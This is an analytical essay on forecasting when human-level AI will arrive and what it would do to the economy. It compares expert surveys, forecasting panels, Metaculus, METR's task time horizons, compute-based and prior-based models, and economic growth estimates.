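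## What surveys and forecasting panels say about timing

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outdo human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a standing panel, and volunteers answer them on the forecasting website Metaculus. The central dates from these sources for some form of human-level AI range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the organisers asked and how they worded it.

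### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts asks mainly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking. With fixed probabilities, a respondent says how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. With fixed years, she gives the chance that HLMI will exist after ten years, twenty years and so on. People who get the fixed-years version tend to give later dates, although the two versions should agree, since someone who names 2045 as her 50% year should also say 50% when asked about 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

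Each respondent supplies only three points. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. People call that year the median forecast, but it may differ from the year by which half the respondents expect HLMI. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95%, 40% and 30%, the average is 55%, although two of the three think it will probably not exist by then.

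Reporting a single year also hides how uncertain the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by Tom Adamczewski, recommends giving two points on the probability curve instead. His summary, which combines answers about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance that machines could do them all by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle 60% of the forecast therefore covers 55 years.

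### Four surveys of AI researchers

The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50% in each of the four surveys. The last column comes from a separate question about when machines could take over every occupation.

| Fieldwork | Respondents analysed | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
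| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported that it then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval, though the survey can't confirm this. Over the next fourteen months, the date moved another five years closer.

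AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old at publication, so the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or an AI system reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

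The low response rate is a more serious problem. It was 15% in 2023, and a commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. The survey team found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about those groups but can't reveal the opinions of people who never answered. Suppose a tenth of those invited replied and gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, while the rest would have given it 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 32%.

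### The 69-year gap

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do a teacher's job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because researchers were asked when automating occupations would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

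The gap has several possible causes. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. People given the occupations question began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Some may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. According to Portfolio, the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. The gap was still 56 years in the fourth survey.

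Whatever its cause, the gap is evidence about the survey, not about AI. AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents from the same population, so there is no reason to think one group knew something the other didn't. Changing the wording moved the answer by 69 years, compared with the 19 years that the HLMI date moved after eight years of progress in AI. Quoting either 2047 or 2116 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI, without saying which question they answered, would therefore be a mistake.

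Changes over time are more informative, because an error that stays constant from one survey to the next doesn't affect the difference between them. Both dates have moved closer since 2022, so the direction of that change doesn't depend on the wording of the question, but its size does. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. From 2016 to 2022, the two dates didn't move in the same direction, and the date for occupations moved about 25 years further away.

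### What the 2026 panel's condition does

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The April and May 2026 round used an unusually demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

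In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, we multiply:

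P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given that it arrives before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives an overall median of 2057 or 2058 for the experts. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The effect grows quickly as doubt about AGI increases. Someone who gave only a 50% chance of AGI before 2100 would have an overall median of 2100, even if her conditional median were 2040.

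The panel's question also combines when AGI arrives with when people recognise it. Panellists had to forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so if a system met the definition in 2045 but most panellists didn't agree until 2050, the right answer would be 2050. This lets the institute settle the question without designing a test for every office job, but it makes the answer depend on the panellists' future opinions.

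A similar question caused confusion in 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and experts predicted what share of the panel would say that the rapid one fitted best. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute misreported as the chance they gave the rapid scenario. An expert could answer 23% while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose that scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, but the original version still appears in a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also objected that anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to choose it, because there were only three options.

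### Metaculus and the short timelines

Metaculus publishes forecasts for two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier question requires a single system that can pass a set of tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game. The harder one adds a longer Turing test and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts, even those whose conditions include robotics, went from about 50 years ahead to about five as of 2025, which implies a date of around 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, each with more than 1,700 forecasters.

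The harder date has therefore probably slipped by about two years, although "five years" is a round number. Most of the slip could come from the passage of time, even if the forecasters saw no bad news. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in each coming year has a median forecast about six and a half years ahead. If a year passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median moves one year later. Over a year and a half, her median would slip by a year and a half, which is not much less than two years.

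Leaders of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Some people who fear the technology expect it just as soon. Daniel Kokotajlo postponed his date for AGI to about 2030 in 2025, but a year later *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted him as saying that an "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones, even most people with these fears expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

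These dates differ from the panel's 2050 partly because the definitions differ. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and the Romanian site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A system could easily meet this definition without outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years, though the sample is far too small and informal to represent the field.

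### What respondents expect AI to change

The 2026 panel also rated AI on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

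Whether AI will rank with agriculture or higher by 2040 is about as close as any of these surveys comes to asking whether it will be a historic milestone. The experts gave that a 35% chance, but gave only about a 20% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI existed. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many panellists think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

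Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

Most AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to speed up technological progress dramatically, but not immediately. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median estimate of a 20% chance that this would happen within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably right, while half thought it was probably wrong.

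Later rounds drew more attention for their questions about catastrophe. In the fourth survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% the year before. AI Impacts reported that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm.

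The form of the question matters here too. In another study, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, since a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. But readers who saw only the first result would get a very different idea of what researchers think from readers who saw only the second.

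### Whose opinion should count

Past results don't settle whether to trust specialists or superforecasters more, but the choice would have made little difference in the 2026 panel, where their median dates for AGI were only three years apart. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date, 2028, for an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more doubtful than specialists about the Mathematical Olympiad, so they aren't consistently the more cautious group.

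Experts disagree much more with one another. In 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger, the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%. Better information might not make them agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

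Company leaders have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a good reason to count them as experts on when AGI will arrive. But they also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of AGI, and people who expect it soon are more likely to found or join such a company. Conference authors are probably a biased sample in the other direction, since many of those who expected AGI soon have gone to companies that publish less. Nobody has measured these biases, so we can't correct the forecasts for them.

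Keeping the groups' forecasts separate is more useful than averaging them. The midpoint between a company leader's 2028 and the panel's 2050 is 2039, a date that neither may think especially likely. With separate forecasts, readers can ask what each group would have to be wrong about for the other to be right.

### What agreement and drift are worth

The methods that show a shift towards earlier dates are less independent than they look, which weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users all watched the same models appear, and many read each other's forecasts. The same is true of the people Mother Jones quotes, who belong to a small community. Two of the most alarmed, Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Agreement among people who share evidence mostly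 shows that they interpret it in the same way.

Repeated revisions in one direction may also be a sign of poor forecasting. If a forecaster expects that next year she will assign a higher probability to AGI by 2040, she should raise her probability now, so a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't predictably go one way. The HLMI date moved closer in both of the last two surveys of AI researchers, which suggests that researchers may have reacted too slowly to progress. But two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and Kokotajlo's changes of mind show that the next one could go the other way.

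These forecasts are too sensitive to wording to support a particular year, but they count against extreme confidence. In 2023, researchers estimated a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2037. The 2026 panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In the fourth survey, the chance of HLMI by 2040 is a little under 50%, and Metaculus users think a system will probably have met their criteria by then. Someone who says AGI before 2040 is practically impossible, or practically certain, therefore needs evidence that most of these people lack or have misjudged.

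## What can be extrapolated from measured trends

A forecaster can forecast AGI from measured trends rather than start by asking people for a date. This means finding an ability of AI systems that has grown steadily and estimating when it will reach a level that matters. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

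### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group now calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
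2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of its attempts at three-hour tasks, 50% at twelve-hour tasks and 20% at 48-hour tasks.

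The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may always succeed on some and always fail on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

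In 2025 the leading models' time horizon was about 110 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 12 hours is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. When METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its tests, it gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have both put it at about four months. Counting from February 2026, the time horizon would reach a working month in about 11 months at the 89-day rate, 15 months at the four-month rate and 24 months at the 196-day rate.

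Choosing 196 days rather than 89 therefore moves the date by more than a year, and we can't tell from the data which to use. A long window includes years when companies built models quite differently, while a short one contains so few models that one unusual release can change the slope. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR re-estimated its models on the new tests, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

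The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from either end of that interval or from the central estimate.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
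| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

These dates span more than two years, even though all of them rest on the assumption that growth stays exponential. METR defends that assumption on the grounds that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But a logistic curve also looks exponential before it bends, and METR notes that small differences in early data can give very different ceilings. The good fit so far is a reason to expect another doubling or two, but it is much weaker evidence that the trend will last for ten.

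Such extrapolations can go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### When the tests run out

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find where its success rate falls to one half. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. METR had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but in its progress report for February, METR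 (2026) already called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated".

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. The measurements were therefore not reliable enough to check the extrapolation when a check was needed.

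Other tests have run out even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on a corrected version. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles based on Chollet's idea of intelligence, had a similar fate. Leading models scored in the low single digits when it came out in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% the following February. (A third version followed, on which GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.)

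Steady progress can produce such a rise, even though it looks like acceleration. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a typical problem go up tenfold every six months, starting at 1 to 100. Its score will be about 1%, then 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The score rises 8 points in the first six months, 82 points over the next year, and 8 points in the last six months. A test with problems of similar difficulty is informative only during that middle year. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years of release.

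A saturated test shows that AI can solve that kind of problem, and people who said in 2025 that Tier 4 would stay hard for AI for many years were wrong. But a system that scores 98% on Tier 4 could be about to do a mathematician's whole job, or it could still be unable to choose a worthwhile problem.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which follows a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,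 for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What a month of software work leaves out

Suppose the trend holds and, in 2027, a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a working month. To predict AGI from that, one has to assume that the result extends to other kinds of work, that success half the time is enough, that performance on tests carries over to messy conditions, and that progress won't slow before the remaining gaps close.

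METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were growing exponentially in several fields, but from very different levels. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If they doubled every four months, they would take roughly two years to reach the level software had then. The self-driving horizon was doubling only about every 20 months. Computer use has improved considerably since these mid-2025 figures, so the gaps may now be smaller, but a software horizon still can't be read as a horizon for work in general.

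**Reliability.** Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of METR's 16-hour estimate for its 50% horizon. That ratio corresponds to b = 1 in the formula above. With the same slope, a model that completes half of month-long tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 42 hours, and 99% of tasks lasting about 1 hour 40 minutes. Raising its 80% horizon to a month would take two more doublings, or between six and thirteen months at the rates in the table. Raising its 99% horizon to a month would take between six and seven doublings. METR expects the higher horizons to follow a similar trend, but says it would need many more tasks to measure 99% accurately. It is also unclear how reliable AGI must be, since people don't complete 99% of their month-long projects.

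METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR timed knew little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes are rarely penalized. He concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because a model that fails at clean tasks is unlikely to succeed at messy ones, so the measure is at least evidence of what models can't yet do. But METR did find that agents performed worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

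Better evidence on this point came in autumn 2026, when AI companies began publishing how often agents succeed at work done by the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for research tasks in March and October. The last two rows of the table come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's figures, with the geometric mean of the endpoints of each time range as the task length.

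| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon on real research is far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for a model measured the previous spring, but it doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved. Naam stresses the 80% figures and concludes that real-world progress is much slower than in the forecasts. Someone who looked only at the 50% figures would conclude that the trend is intact. Both conclusions fit OpenAI's data, because agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

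This calculation is crude because it uses two points for each month and extrapolates well beyond them to reach the 80% values. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. The averages also hide large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

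Naam compares the companies' figures with time horizons predicted from scores on Epoch's index of general capability. At 80% success, the predictions were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He grants that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. That would explain much of the gap, but the predictions would still be three or four times longer than the companies' figures.

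The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that the fast pace of progress since 2024 will end in 2026 or 2027. Companies achieved much of that pace through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When this took 1% of the computing budget, a company could do ten times as much of it by increasing the total budget by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, doing ten times as much requires a total budget five and a half times as large.

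AI might instead speed up its own development. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Outsiders can't check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on whether investors are willing to keep increasing the budget.

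### Models that turn trends into dates

An extrapolated horizon doesn't by itself give a date for AGI, because someone has to decide what horizon would be enough. Forecasters have built explicit models to get from a horizon to a date.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential early forecast based on measured trends in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much computation the best-funded project could afford each year. In her model, transformative AI becomes feasible in the year when the affordable amount overtakes the required amount. Nobody knew the required amount, so she estimated it from several biological comparisons. These ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations, to all the computation in the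 nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10^41. She weighted the comparisons by plausibility and got a median date of around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Two of the model's three inputs are measurable trends, which Sarma and colleagues think carry predictive information because they follow from the economics of hardware. The third input, a comparison with biology, is much less certain. If the computation a project could effectively use grew tenfold every two years, the lowest and highest comparisons would give dates 34 years apart. Measuring chips or budgets can't narrow that range, but experience can narrow it a little. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about twenty times the computation of a growing brain, yet it did not transform the economy, which counts against the lowest comparison. Cotra had already given that comparison little weight because engineers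 would probably train machines less efficiently than childhood trains a brain.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, starts from METR's horizon instead of biology. Its model estimates how long a horizon an AI system would need before it could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It then accounts for how automated coding would speed up AI research and how limits on computing power would slow it down. In an April 2026 update, the group put METR's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

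Two people using the same model and the same data thus differed by two years, mostly because the required horizon is a matter of judgement. If a horizon of one working month were enough, the simple extrapolation at four months a doubling would give May 2027. A horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, would take another 6.9 doublings and be reached in the autumn of 2029, or in late 2031 at 196 days a doubling. These dates are for an automated coder, which is not AGI, although the group expects it to lead to AGI quickly.

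### Starting from seventy years of failure

Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, deliberately ignored nearly all of this evidence in a 2021 report. He asked what probability someone should assign to AGI if they knew only when research on it began, how much effort had gone into it and that it hadn't yet succeeded. He called the answers "semi-informative priors" because they use a little information about AGI and are meant to be updated with the rest.

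In the simplest version each year is one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n)

Each failure makes the next success look slightly less likely. Davidson's central choice for the first year was 1/300, based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals and with rare technologies of great impact. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, there have been 70 years without AGI. The chance for the next year is then 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of ten more failures is

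369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 10/379, or about 2.6%, for AGI within ten years.

The AI Futures dates are hard to reconcile with a ten-year chance of 2.6%, and changing the first-year chance doesn't help much. A first-year chance of 1/100 raises the ten-year figure to 5.6%. Even with a first-year chance of 1/2 in 1956, the ten-year figure after seventy years without AGI would be 10/81, or 12%. The calculation uses no evidence about what AI systems can do, so it would give 2.6% even if the best system of 2026 were far less capable than GPT-6 Astra.

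Counting years as attempts also gives 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried versions that counted growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, and his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036. For example, suppose that one attempt is the average yearly effort of the past 70 years, and that the next ten years contain as much effort as all 70 together. The next decade then counts as 70 attempts, and the chance of success becomes 70/439, or 16%.

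The trend-based models, by contrast, account for rapid improvement but not for how often researchers have thought they were close and then met an obstacle that their measurements didn't show. We can combine the two kinds of evidence by using Davidson's figure as the starting probability and updating it on the measured trends. Suppose that progress like that of the past few years is ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. A starting probability of 2.6% then rises to about 21%, and one of 16% rises to about 65%.

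The factor of ten is invented, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about how large it should be. It should be large if software horizons seldom grow this fast without general ability following soon after. It should be small if companies can keep improving at tasks that a program can score while judgement and dependability lag behind. OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that this second pattern has been happening.

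## Economic evidence on how much such systems would change

Economists have tried to estimate how much the economy would change if companies built AI that could do most of what people do at work, without settling when that would happen. Estimates of AI's effect on annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 30 percentage points or more. Much of that gap comes from differences in the AI being considered rather than in the economics, because the low estimates mostly concern AI like today's and the high ones concern machines that can replace any worker.

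The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling roughly every 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years. Economists who write about AI call this explosive growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks how likely it is by 2100.

### Replacing researchers and workers

Davidson notes that annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He explains this by a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since. Machines that could do any human job, including research, would restore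 the loop, because a richer economy can build more machines.

Whether growth then accelerates depends on how output responds to additional machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (including those that do the work of people) and β measures how strongly output responds to them. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find. On an estimate from American data, doubling research effort eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output, and the better technology brings it to 2.5 times its old level. The next round of investment can therefore more than double the machines, and growth speeds up. This happens whenever β is above 0.68.

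Today β is about 0.3, because most machines need people to work with them. Doubling the machines and the research effort would therefore raise output by 54%, so each round of investment pays for a smaller next round. Replacing workers matters so much in these models because it would raise β from about 0.3 to near 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without any new ideas, provided AI workers are cheap enough to build. They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which at 2023 prices implies about $15,000 of hardware and power for each AI worker. Output could then grow by 30% a year if people invested a fifth of their income, as people in rich countries have often done. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, also a respectable estimate, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they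 earn. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth at more than a third if machines can do every human job for less than a person costs. His overall probability for this century is above 10% in his conclusion and about 30% in a later appendix. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

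The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions, from Eurasia to Flinders Island near Tasmania, that were cut off from one another for about 10,000 years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population at the start of that period. A perfect match would happen by chance only once in 120 times, though the larger regions had other advantages too. But the data before 1500 are so poor that growth may have jumped once, around the industrial revolution, rather than accelerated smoothly. Models fitted to the whole record also imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. Davidson's reply, that the loop has been broken since 1880, is reasonable, but it means that the mechanism has not been tested in any modern economy.

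Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for human service, and judge most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they point out that Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers defeated both bans. But Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself, so the case is weak evidence about whether a country could restrain their use at home. Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, it may be likely that at least one is. If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the objections overlap, which lowers the figure, but the combined chance is still a reason not to dismiss them one at a time.

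### The case for modest effects

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimated what AI would do to American productivity within ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain is

share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He builds up the two numbers from other people's studies:

1. About 20% of the work in the American economy, by value, consists of tasks that current AI could speed up.
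2. Employers will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the total saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are unusually easy to learn.

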